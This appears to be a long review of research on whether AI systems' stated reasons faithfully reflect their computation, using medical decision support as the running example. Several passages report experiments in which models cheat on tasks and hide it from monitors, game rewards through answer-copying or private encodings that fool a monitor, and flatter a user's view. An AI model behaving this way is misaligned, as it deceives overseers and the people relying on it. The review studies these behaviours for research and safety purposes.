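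The verifier may learn only to detect differences in style. If researchers produce the idle rationales by asking a model to make up a justification, those texts may be longer or smoother than the others, and the verifier could score well on new prompts by detecting those differences alone. In the hint tests of Chen and colleagues, the chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that disclosed it. When the same method produced all the pairs, success on held-out prompts is therefore weak evidence that the verifier has learned more than style.

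Harder tests would be more informative. Researchers could rewrite both rationales in the same style and length and check whether the verifier still distinguishes them. They could train it on rationales that conceal the use of a hint and test it on ones that conceal a memorised answer. They could also compare it with a simple classifier given only length and word counts. The most informative test would be to have the verifier predict which steps matter in rationales that a model wrote in ordinary use, then intervene on the model's activations to check those predictions.

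A verifier that sees only the text of a rationale cannot determine whether the rationale led to the advice. Two systems could give the same three sentences about anaesthetic risk, even if those sentences led to the advice in only one of them. A text-only verifier would have to give both the same verdict. It can at best estimate how often rationales of that kind are causal, which might help a hospital decide which cases to send for a full test. To judge an individual case, the verifier would also need the activations of the model that wrote the rationale.

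## Training and designing models to give faithful reasons

Tests can show that a system's rationales are unfaithful, but to make them more faithful, a developer has to train the model differently or build a different kind of model.

### Why ordinary training does not ensure faithfulness

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes training that rewards only the answer as a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a rewarded answer. A useful chain can still misstate what caused the answer. Suppose a developer rewards the system in the surgery case whenever its advice matches that of an expert panel. If the patient's age determines the advice, the reward is the same whether the chain discusses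 age or anaesthetic risk.

Answer-only training sometimes makes a chain of thought a better guide to what the model will do. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports such gains after training on problems of medium difficulty, but almost none after training on very hard ones. The paper suggests that the model settles into narrower, more predictable patterns of reasoning. The gains often occurred when answers depended less on the chain, so they are weak evidence that the written steps had more influence on the answers.

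A developer could reward the rationale itself, but the judge would see only the text. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, make this criticism of MARIO, an earlier method that rewards rationales for leading an outside model to the correct answer. A fluent paragraph about anaesthetic risk would score well under such a reward, regardless of what produced the advice. Penalising the content of reasoning can also remove that content from the text, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can happen even when the penalty applies only to the output.

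### Rewarding rationales that predict the model's answers

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use simulatability as the reward, meaning how well a reader of the rationale can predict the system's other outputs.

1. Make pairs of cases. In the simpler version, the original case contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the counterfactual case leaves it out.
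2. Have the model write a chain of thought and an answer for both.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the original case with its chain and answer, and have it predict the answer to the counterfactual case. The chain counts as faithful if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the chain, which shows whether the chain helped.
4. Have the model rewrite each chain that failed so that it states the cue's influence openly. The model gets up to ten attempts to produce a chain from which the simulator predicts correctly.
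5. Train the model on the results, then repeat from the second step for up to six rounds.

The training minimises this quantity, apart from a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite:

loss = −R × log p(faithful chain and answer) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful chain and answer))

The weight R depends on whether the chain helped or misled the simulator. Suppose the system in the surgery case advises against the operation only because a colleague's note does. A chain that mentions only anaesthetic risk would lead the simulator to expect the same advice without the note, so training makes that chain less likely. If the note had no influence, a chain that gave it as a reason would also mislead the simulator.

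Hase and Potts trained GPT-OSS-120B and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They measured how well a simulator could separate answers that depended on the cue from answers that didn't:

score = √(share of cue-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)

Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions covering logic, ethics and law. A simulator that flags every answer scores zero. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of the cue-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator given only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the chains of thought. In a smaller GPT-OSS model, training on general exam questions also raised the score on medical ones.

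Instructions achieved much less than training. Hase and Potts told the largest Qwen3 model to reason from general principles, explain its reasoning exhaustively, satisfy a definition of faithfulness, or pass the simulation test described in the prompt. Training beat the best of these prompts by 25 points. Instructions hardly change GPT-OSS-120B's style of reasoning, so for that model they varied the amount of reasoning instead, and training beat the best setting by 35 points. Rewriting the failed chains also worked better than plain reinforcement learning, which makes progress only when the model writes a faithful chain unaided. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten, and it did better on unfamiliar cues. The training usually lowered accuracy by one or two points.

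A model trained to give faithful reasons may still follow a cue in the prompt, such as the user's opinion. One question came from a woman who had eaten her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt added the user's view that this was no big deal. GPT-OSS-120B first argued that eating it was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and sided with the user. A doctor would want to know if a system changes its answers to match the user's view, but a system that didn't do so would be better.

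The method helped much less with ordinary changes to a case. When a language model generated more varied counterfactual cases, such as questions that ask for the least of something instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On the law questions and one set of ethics questions, it rose just as much when the simulator did not see the chain, because the answers had become easier to predict. Training on either cues or these varied cases did not help with the other.

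Training also did little for cues that count against an option. In the largest Qwen3 model, the score for cues that favour an option rose from 34% to 72%, but the score for cues against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, rose only from 53% to 57%. This gap is serious for medicine, where allergies, contraindications and warnings all count against an option. The models may have learned mainly to recognise and report suggestions in favour of an answer, which is a much narrower skill than reporting what caused the answer.

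Cheah and colleagues trained models to give better post-hoc explanations. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question, recorded whether the answer changed, and had the model explain the new answer. The reward was 1 if the explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. For inserted words, the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The figures reported for opinions are higher, but they match the results of a different experiment in the paper to three decimal places, so one set may be a copying error.

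That other experiment trained the models to output yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They learned this, but their explanations still did not mention the insertion. A system may therefore be able to report an influence when a doctor asks about it directly, yet still leave it out of its rationale.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. The models did not copy more of the prompt into their explanations, but the explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. The record of which insertions mattered came from the model before training, so as the model changed, the reward may have favoured accurate descriptions of decisions it would no longer make. Training transferred weakly between inserted words and opinions in Llama, and not at all in Qwen.

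### Rewarding reasoning that is informative about the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The objective is the mutual information I(O; Z | X), the information that the chain Z gives about the output O beyond what the prompt X already gives. To estimate it, the trainer samples 16 chains for the same prompt and scores each one:

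information score = log p(output | prompt, its own chain) − log [average of p(output | prompt, chain) over all 16 chains]

total reward = task reward + min(a × information score, b)

The constants a and b control how strongly the score counts, and Anwar and colleagues also divide the score by the length of the output. The score is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label which chains are honest. Suppose one of the 16 attempts at the surgery case advises against operating. If the model gives that advice a probability of 90% after that attempt's chain and 45% on average across the 16 chains, the score is log(0.90 ÷ 0.45), or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. If the advice has a probability of 90% whichever chain precedes it, the score is zero.

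They tried the reward on three tasks that each offered a way to cheat. Programs had to pass only two visible tests, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and a trivial statement could pass as the formal translation of a theorem. Another language model, the monitor, read each chain and judged whether the output would cheat. In some runs, the model earned extra reward when the monitor found nothing wrong, which gave it an incentive to hide cheating.

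With the task reward alone, the model's reasoning on the mathematics and theorem tasks came to look like genuine work even as the model cheated in its outputs. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. With the information reward added, the monitor remained largely accurate. The model stopped cheating on the programming task, never started on the mathematics task, and cheated less on the theorem task. The modified training of Jia and colleagues exposed cheating but did not stop it. The results probably differ because a model rewarded by the monitor loses that reward when its reasoning reveals cheating.

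Anwar and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 0 to 4, how fully each chain accounted for the answer:

| Task | Task reward only | With monitor's reward | With monitor's and information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.81 | 1.67 | 2.60 |
| Mathematics | 2.13 | 3.27 | 3.33 |
| Theorems | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.47 |

They did not test whether the reasons in a chain are the model's true reasons. Cheating is a property of the output, and a monitor can predict it from a chain that leaves out why the model cheated. A chain can score well without mentioning what prompted its reasoning, as with the information-flow measures of Jia and colleagues. The main experiments also used models with at most 8 billion parameters and included no medical or legal advice.

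The obvious way to game the reward is to state the answer in the chain. Anwar and colleagues saw no such copying in their main experiments, so they tried to provoke it by describing the reward to GPT-OSS-120B while training it on science questions. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of chains contained the answer at least twice. When the prompt said that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share was 55.1% and the information score was about a quarter higher. When the prompt described the reward in full, the share was 26.0%, compared with 2.0% for a model given the same description but trained without the information reward.

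Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models do not generally game the reward, because a judge found deliberate exploitation in only about 1% of chains and the score rose only slightly. This seems too reassuring, because copying does raise the score when the 16 attempts disagree, and those are the difficult cases in which a doctor most needs an explanation. They are right that copying gains nothing when all the attempts reach the same answer, since each chain then predicts every output equally well. In separate runs, giving the reward too much weight led a small model to maximise it with degenerate outputs, many of which contained no program.

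A model could also earn the reward by reasoning in a private code, because the score uses the model's own probabilities. To test this, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a model with 3 billion parameters for solving equations while convincing the monitor that it would fail. Of five runs with the information reward, one produced clear reasoning and three partly fooled the monitor, in some cases by including errors that the model ignored when it answered. The fifth produced text that the monitor could not follow, and it had the highest information score even though the model could no longer solve the equations. Scoring the chains with a different model's probabilities might prevent this, but Anwar and colleagues did not try it.

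### Deriving the answer and the explanation from the same reasoning

Researchers were training models to explain themselves long before chains of thought became common. *e-SNLI* (2018) used human-written explanations to train models to explain whether one sentence followed from another. Some versions predicted the answer before the explanation, and others did the reverse. *Are Training Resources Insufficient?* (2021) reviews such designs and cites a finding that models trained to predict and explain jointly gave more faithful explanations than models that explained first. But Hase and Potts recount that, by 2019, researchers had made such a model contradict its own explanation by changing the prompt in ways that should not have mattered.

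Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, use a stricter form of joint training. The model first writes a compact reasoning sequence. It then receives either the command to answer or the command to explain, and works from that sequence each time:

answer = model(question, reasoning, "ANSWER")

explanation = model(question, reasoning, "EXPLAIN")

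The explanation is generated without access to the answer, so it can't be a justification made up to fit it. In one experiment, the model learned a fictional lender's rules for mortgages. For one applicant, the reasoning was just "1,0,0,0,1". The first four digits recorded decisions about the loan and the applicant's income, age and debts, and the last digit meant the lender should issue the mortgage. The explanation expressed these digits in sentences.

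Cahlik and colleagues trained five models on 2,000 cases for each task and tested them on 200. These are the ranges across the five models, for a decision tree over abstract numbers and for the mortgage rules:

| Task and training | Answer correct | Explanation's conclusion correct | Answer and explanation agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, no shared reasoning | 45.0–52.0% | 97.5–99.5% | 43.5–50.5% |
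| Decision tree, shared reasoning | 71.5–87.5% | 71.5–87.5% | 99.5–100% |
| Mortgages, no shared reasoning | 81.0–86.5% | 93.5–99.0% | 82.0–87.5% |
| Mortgages, shared reasoning | 97.0–100% | 97.0–100% | 100% |

Without shared reasoning on the decision tree, the models guessed their answers but wrote nearly perfect explanations, often for the opposite answer. Shared reasoning made the explanations less accurate, but when an answer was wrong, the explanation nearly always contained the same mistake. An explanation that reproduces the system's error is much more useful to a loan officer than a correct argument the system didn't use.

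Cahlik and colleagues also altered the reasoning by flipping random digits in one model's sequences, and almost all the changes were reflected in the explanations and answers. This shows that both outputs depend on the sequence, but not that every digit matters. The sequence already contains the final decision, so the model could copy its answer from the last digit and ignore the other four. A better test would flip only the digit for income and have the model rewrite the rest of the sequence.

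Extending the method to medicine is harder because the trainer has no decision tree from which to write correct reasoning. Cahlik and colleagues suggest using an ordinary chain of thought as the shared sequence. The answer and the explanation would then agree, but the explanation would leave out anything the chain left out.

### Building models that people can read

A more radical proposal for high-stakes decisions is to use only models that need no separate explanation. If a lender applied those mortgage rules directly, a refused customer could see exactly which rule was decisive, and a regulator could check the rules once for everyone. The explanation could not differ from the computation, because the rules would be both. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for such models. She argues that they often predict about as well as opaque ones when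 the data consist of well-defined facts.

This argument is strong for a loan application with eight numbers on it, but weaker for a system that has to read a referral letter, because no short list of rules can do that. A hospital could have a language model extract the facts from the letter and a simple rule weigh them. That would let people inspect how the facts were weighed, but not how the model extracted them.

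In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) try to make the language model itself readable. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models were trained on Python code, and the researchers looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

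One circuit, with 12 components and nine connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One component detects the opening mark, another identifies its type, and the attention mechanism copies the type to the end. Across their circuits, Gao and colleagues found that disabling the rest of the network preserved performance on the task, while disabling the circuit ruined it.

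Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. Few rationales for medical advice let people predict so specifically when the system will go wrong.

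Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in both training and use, as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The researchers studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many single weights in such models have a recognisable function, unlike those in ordinary models, which might let software do more of this analysis. Even so, current weight-sparse models cannot assess surgical risk and are limited to simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark.

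Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, translating activations between the two at each layer. In early experiments, changing a readable component in the sparse model shifted the ordinary model's output in the expected direction. A sparse model that reproduces one important behaviour, such as how a system weighs age, may be a more realistic goal than a sparse medical adviser.

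Karthik, Liza and Mariia, in *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, propose training a model to skip its later layers when the next word is easy to predict. This would leave less room for hidden computation and might lead the model to write out more of its reasoning, though longer reasoning is not necessarily more faithful.

### Whether a trained measure still measures faithfulness

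Any measure used as a reward may stop being evidence of faithfulness, because the model may learn to score well without being faithful. *Position* (2026) argues for training language models to be self-consistent, and treats a chain of thought as faithful if it agrees with the model's behaviour on other cases. But a model can learn to predict its behaviour from general patterns, as a colleague might, without basing its rationale on what caused the output.

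*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. They built a system that looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. Experiments like this produced thousands of questions, with known answers, about whether a particular edit would change a model's behaviour.

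They then trained two Qwen models to answer such questions about themselves. Both improved on hint tests and on conversations from a different source, neither of which was used in training. This is better transfer than Hase and Potts found, and it is evidence against the view that models only ever memorise a test's format.

The training seems to have taught the models how models like them tend to behave, and the results don't show that they used information about their own workings. Claude Opus 4.8, which was given only the conversation, predicted the effects about as well as the trained models did. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

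Training the models to write explanations, which are what a doctor would read, worked less well. Only the larger model became better at attributing its answers to hints. On new conversations, the explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong.

A convincing test therefore has to differ from the training in more than wording. A developer who trained on hints in favour of an answer should test on warnings against one, and on ordinary facts such as the patient's age. The developer should also use a different kind of measure. If the reward came from a simulator's predictions, the developer should test by intervening on the model's activations, for example by replacing the signal for age and checking that the advice changes as the rationale implies. A model that had learned to satisfy the simulator through style alone would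 probably fail this test.

Every such evaluation should include the comparison between models that Karvonen and colleagues made. If a second model trained on the same data explains the first model's advice equally well, the first model's rationales may still be useful, but they offer no special insight into its computation.

The most demanding test would change how much a factor influences the system's advice after the training for faithfulness has ended. The developer could retrain the surgery system to give age less weight, using only cases and correct advice, with no rationales, and then use counterfactual cases to confirm that age matters less. If the rationales also mention age less often, they probably reflect the system's computation. If they mention it as often as before, they are repeating what the system learned in the earlier training.

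## Turning internal evidence into an explanation an expert can check

A patching experiment may show that a signal in one layer of the model carries most of the effect of a patient's age, but a doctor can't use that finding until someone puts it into medical terms. Orgad, Barez and colleagues call this translation a "critical bottleneck" in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. In their example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, which a map of the pixels that activated the model doesn't show.

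### From the doctor's "why?" to a reply

Barez's January 2026 agenda describes the most complete procedure for this translation. It is a proposal, "not a finished system", and its medical examples are invented. An agent (a language model that chooses and runs other software tools) would take the doctor's question, investigate the model that gave the advice, and reply in medical language. Its tools would include an activation decoder.

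Suppose the doctor asks why the system advised against surgery for the 72-year-old. The agent begins by listing mechanisms that could have produced the advice. Barez gives four:

- Age counted against surgery directly.
- Age triggered a general risk signal, which counted against surgery.
- Age made the model retrieve what its training data contained about operations on elderly patients.
- Age, symptoms and medical history acted in combination.

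A doctor would respond differently to each of these hypotheses. A direct penalty for age looks like prejudice, a risk estimate may be partly justified, and retrieved outcomes may be out of date. The agent starts with the hypotheses that are most probable and easiest to test.

Next, the agent looks for the components that made this recommendation depend on age, which may be only some of the neurons related to age. It might use a sparse autoencoder to look for a single concept, or circuit tracing to follow a path through the model. It then disables each candidate and drops it if the recommendation doesn't change.

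The signal it has found might represent age, risk or both, so the agent tests it on invented patients with each combination:

| Patient | Signal for age | Signal for any risk, including age | Signal for medical risk factors only | Signal for old age and high risk together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35, few risk factors | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| 35, many risk factors | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak |
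| 72, few risk factors | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| 72, many risk factors | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The top and bottom rows each have the same entry in every column, so only the unusual patients in the middle can distinguish the hypotheses. A strong response to both would support the hypothesis that age triggers a general risk signal. The hypothesis about retrieved outcomes is harder to test because those outcomes might act through the same risk signal, and the agenda includes no case that would isolate their effect.

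To write the reply, the agent maps each component to a concept and then to a term that doctors use. For example, a signal for the size of a number might become "the patient's age". The agent then joins these terms into a causal account, with the most influential factors first. This ranking works well only when factors act separately. Suppose the system advises against surgery in 80% of runs when the patient is 72 and has a heart murmur, but in 20% if the tester removes either fact or both. Each fact then seems to account for the whole 60-point difference, so the explanation should state that the two mattered together.

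The finished explanation in the surgery case ranks age, acting through perceived risk, above the clinical signs. It also shows that the model processed those signs, so the doctor knows that entering the vital signs again would not help. The doctor can concentrate on whether being 72 is a good enough reason to withhold an operation from someone this fit. The explanation does not show how much age mattered. Adding that the system would advise against surgery in only 20% of runs for an otherwise identical 52-year-old would fill that gap.

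If the doctor objects that age should not outweigh the clinical findings, the agent would compare several edits to the model, such as weakening the link between age and risk or retraining on suitable cases, and ask the doctor to approve one. After changing the weights permanently, it would check that age no longer dominates, that other medical reasoning has not suffered, and that the model has not started to rely on a substitute such as date of birth. The edit would affect every later patient, although the doctor may have been right only about this one. Part of the proposed check is circular. In one example, the agent adjusts the model until the activation decoder answers "no" to whether a factor is influencing the decision, then uses the same decoder to check the edit. The edit may only have changed the activations in a way that the decoder misreads, so counterfactual cases are a better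 test. Simpler methods may work just as well, since Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models.

### How errors build up

An error at any stage carries over into the finished explanation. Suppose the agent finds the right components 90% of the time, attaches the right concept to them 90% of the time, and words the medical account correctly 90% of the time. If these errors are independent, the probability that all three steps are right is:

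0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If each of the three steps succeeds 90% of the time and their errors are independent, about 27% of explanations would contain at least one mistake. Under the same assumption of independence, each step would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time for 95% of explanations to be entirely right. Errors may not be independent, however. The share of fully correct explanations could be as high as 90% if all three steps fail on the same cases, or as low as 70% if no two steps ever fail on the same case.

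The reader may have no way to notice that the agent has mislabeled a signal. For example, the agent might label a signal "patient's age" when it responds to any number above 50. If the real cause of the advice was a pulse of 68, the agent would still write a fluent paragraph about age, and the doctor would object to a factor that had no influence.

Even simpler systems make errors when they turn evidence into text. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues gave a language model the list of factors behind a treatment prediction and had it write a question for the clinician (*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, 2026). A few of the questions mentioned variables, such as haemoglobin level, that were not in the patient data. Software can catch an invented variable by comparing the text with the record, but a sentence that names a real fact and misstates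 its role in the prediction is much harder to catch.

Testers should use counterfactual cases to test the sentence the doctor reads, in addition to testing the components behind it. A mistake at any stage would tend to make the sentence's predictions fail. Barez also proposes asking the experts comprehension questions, which would reveal correct explanations that readers misunderstand.

### Summaries of hidden reasoning

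Many commercial systems show a summary in place of the chain of thought, and that summary is also a translation. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they receive is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". *Beyond Training* (2026), which lists what outsiders can observe about AI systems, records that as of May 2026 Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models left out even the summary by default. OpenAI's reasoning models also gave callers only summaries, while Google displayed the reasoning in one of its consoles.

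According to Anthropic's earlier guide *Extended thinking*, a different model writes the summary and preserves the "key ideas". But a decisive cause may not look like a key idea. In the surgery case, the chain of thought might contain one short sentence about a colleague's note opposing the operation and forty about anaesthetic risk. A summarising model given only the text can't identify the short sentence as the decisive one.

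Some omissions are deliberate. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show users the raw text, because it may contain harmful content or private details such as the developer's instructions. It recommends showing a summary from a model that also blocks harmful content. This is reasonable for a public chatbot, but in decision support it can hide a cause of the system's advice. If a supplier has told the system to favour conservative treatment, that instruction may be the main reason for the advice against surgery, and the summary may deliberately leave it out.

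These losses add to any unfaithfulness in the chain of thought. If the deciding factor appears in the chain of thought in 70% of cases, and in the summary in 80% of those, the doctor reads about it in 56% of cases.

There is little direct evidence on how well the summaries match the reasoning, because outsiders can't normally see the original. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models and found that it was more detailed than the summaries. Any summary leaves out detail, so this finding doesn't show whether the summaries omitted decisive causes.

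Studies of other kinds of condensed text give some reason for concern. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) examined summaries that models wrote to keep track of conversations in which something was still ambiguous, and found that 62.5% made the ambiguous point seem certain. A summary of medical reasoning that did the same could change "the scan is unclear, but the disease may be localised" to "the disease is localised". Young found that final answers mention hints much less often than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that when open-weight models acknowledged a misleading hint in their reasoning, they left it out of the answer 55.4% of the time. The paper recommends treating any difference between the reasoning and the answer as a possible omission, but a hospital that receives only a summary can't compare the two.

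Summaries also make hint tests harder to interpret. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* repeated these tests on thirty models and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed. The testers could read only summaries of these models' reasoning, so they could not tell whether the models had failed to mention the hints or the summaries had dropped them. GPT-5 did fairly well under the same restriction, so a summary can preserve a hint. A supplier could find out by planting hints, selecting the cases in which the full reasoning relies on them, and counting how many summaries still mention them.

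### Detail, follow-up questions and uncertainty

Barez suggests giving experts a broad account first and letting them ask for more detail. The doctor in the surgery case might read that age was the main factor, then ask how much it changed the advice and which test cases support that figure. An auditor could go further and examine the components. The first answer should include any factor that could reverse the advice, since a busy reader may read nothing else.

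The right level of detail also depends on the reader. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes an imaginary 72-year-old, Margaret, whose medication app urges her to discuss something with her doctor. She asks what she said that caused concern, and the app responds with a count of tired days, an average blood pressure and an adherence score. The reply is accurate, but it confuses her, and she doesn't raise the matter at her next appointment.

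Mathur and Desai want designers to treat explanations as conversations, in which people can ask again or ask for different wording. They also warn of a danger in another scenario, where a travel assistant justifies its suggestion by citing the user's earlier remark about travelling with a child. The user can't tell whether the remark shaped the suggestion or the assistant added it afterwards. Similarly, a doctor who mentions that the patient lives alone may later see this listed among the reasons for avoiding surgery, and the reply will seem attentive whether or not the remark had any effect.

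Software can answer some follow-up questions by running the system on a counterfactual case, such as the same patient at age 52. These answers don't depend on the system's ability to describe itself. An interface could answer as many questions as possible this way and label the rest of its answers as untested.

Designers also need to separate uncertainty about the advice from uncertainty about why the system gave it. A system may advise against surgery in 80% of runs, but this figure does not show how likely it is that age was the reason. It would be more informative to tell the doctor that age had the largest effect in nine out of ten repeated tests, and that the tests could not determine whether it acted directly or through the estimated risk. If the system attaches confidence levels to its explanations, someone has to check those levels by intervening on the system. About nine in ten of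 the explanations given with 90% confidence should pass.

### Whether catching an error shows that the explanation was true

The agenda claims that if an explanation helps an expert catch a hidden error, the explanation must be right. Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation marks are one counterexample, but the highlights contain no claim about the case. An ordinary explanation can contain a false claim and still lead an expert to rightly doubt the system's output.

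Suppose the system advises against surgery because of the patient's age, but its explanation gives high blood pressure as the reason. The doctor sees in the chart that the blood pressure is normal and overrules the advice. The patient gets the right treatment, but the doctor has learned to watch for a mistake about blood pressure that the system doesn't make, and may miss the effect of age on its advice for the next patient.

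The same difficulty arises in one of Barez's examples, in which a system diagnoses a lung infection in a patient who has a cough and breathlessness after a long flight. The explanation is that the model gave too much weight to the cough and too little to the flight and the possibility of jet lag. Jet lag doesn't cause breathlessness, but long flights increase the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, which does. A doctor who reads "flight" may immediately think of a clot, whether or not the explanation describes the model's activations correctly.

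Physicians can also gain a new line of thought from AI information they reject. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, asked 25 physicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four complicated cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician had AI information for three of the cases. One was surprised to see that stopping both fluids and blood-pressure drugs was linked to the best outcome. The physician guessed that a sedative was lowering the patient's blood pressure, and formed a new plan that still included some fluids. In a different case, another physician disagreed with AI information that favored withholding treatment and, while working out why, thought of a kidney complication of liver disease that would justify blood-pressure drugs. The study did not establish which decisions were right.

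When an expert catches an error after reading an explanation, that is only modest evidence that the explanation is true. If half of all explanations are true, and experts catch an error with 60% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, catching an error raises the probability that the explanation was true from 50% to 60%. If Barez added a group of experts who see fluent but deliberately false explanations of test cases, the planned comparison would show how much of the benefit comes just from looking at the case again.

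The agenda also holds that if an edit fixes the problem, the agent must have found the right components. This inference has a similar weakness. If the agent mislabelled a general risk signal as "age", suppressing that signal would still stop the system from over-weighting age. The mistake would appear only when the system began to ignore real dangers, so a successful edit is good evidence only if the checks for side effects are thorough.

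### Designs that support the doctor's own reasoning

If much of the benefit of an explanation comes from prompting the user to look again, a system might do that without explaining itself. *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes hypothesis-driven support, in which the user chooses an option to consider and the system provides evidence for and against it. The system need not recommend anything.

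Miller illustrates this with a prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three and lets the doctor explore each one. The evidence for basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, is the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding. The evidence against it is the lesion's asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour. Miller argues that a recommendation with reasons tends to focus attention on a single option. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions reached a conclusion early and then looked for evidence against it.

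Faithfulness is less urgent in this design because the doctor can check the evidence against medical knowledge and has no machine recommendation to accept. But the shortlist is still a form of advice. If the prototype left out melanoma, the doctor would need to know why, and the system would again have to describe its own computation accurately. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach will probably take more effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when there is time to explore the options.

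The evidence for this approach is mixed. *Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which physicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. They valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy improved little, so the added confidence is not clearly an improvement.

Fischer and colleagues propose that the system question the decision-maker. They list ten subjects for these questions, including the user's assumptions, the relevance of a particular fact, and the point at which the system's prediction would change. Their later prototype, for chronic low back pain, shows the predicted success of three treatments along with five questions. One is whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted effectiveness of surgery from 23.40% to 46.32%. The software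 calculates this change by running the prediction model on an altered case, so the clinician learns how the model responds and still makes the decision.

Six spine specialists who tried the prototype mostly doubted that it would help them reflect. Some questions covered facts they always check, such as previous operations, and others covered facts they thought less important, such as age. But they thought the questions could be useful reminders at the end of a long day, and that novices might learn when to distrust a prediction, for example when it depends heavily on an operation from 20 years ago. These interviews were about the prototype's perceived value, so they do not show whether the questions would prevent mistakes.

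Sivaraman and colleagues divided AI support into smaller pieces, called "reasoning cues", and studied eight kinds, including unusual features of the case, risk scores, what other clinicians had done and a recommended plan. The software derived the cues from the 100 most similar patients in a large set of hospital records. The researchers observed and interviewed six intensive-care teams before the sessions with the 25 physicians.

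The cue closest to a conventional explanation listed up to three features that the patient shared most consistently with similar patients. The researchers saw no sign that it influenced anyone. A list of unusual features had more effect. For one patient, it flagged a history of heart-valve disease, normally a reason to limit fluids, but a recent scan described in the written case notes had found no current valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the cue investigated the contradiction and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. Miller (2018) likewise found that people want explanations of what is surprising, and an experienced doctor gains little from a list of what is typical.

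Merely seeing an option on the screen also influenced the physicians. In another case, 19 of them saw diuretics mentioned. Twelve of those considered giving the drugs, and nine gave them. Of the six physicians who had no AI information, only one considered diuretics. The effect did not depend on what the display showed about the drugs, so a shortlist like the one in Miller's prototype could influence decisions even without recommending anything.

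Only five or six physicians saw each combination of case and display, and none of the cases had a known right answer. The results therefore show how the cues influenced thinking, but not which cues improved decisions. They also do not show that causal explanations are useless, because the cue that had no effect described similarities between patients rather than the cause of a recommendation.

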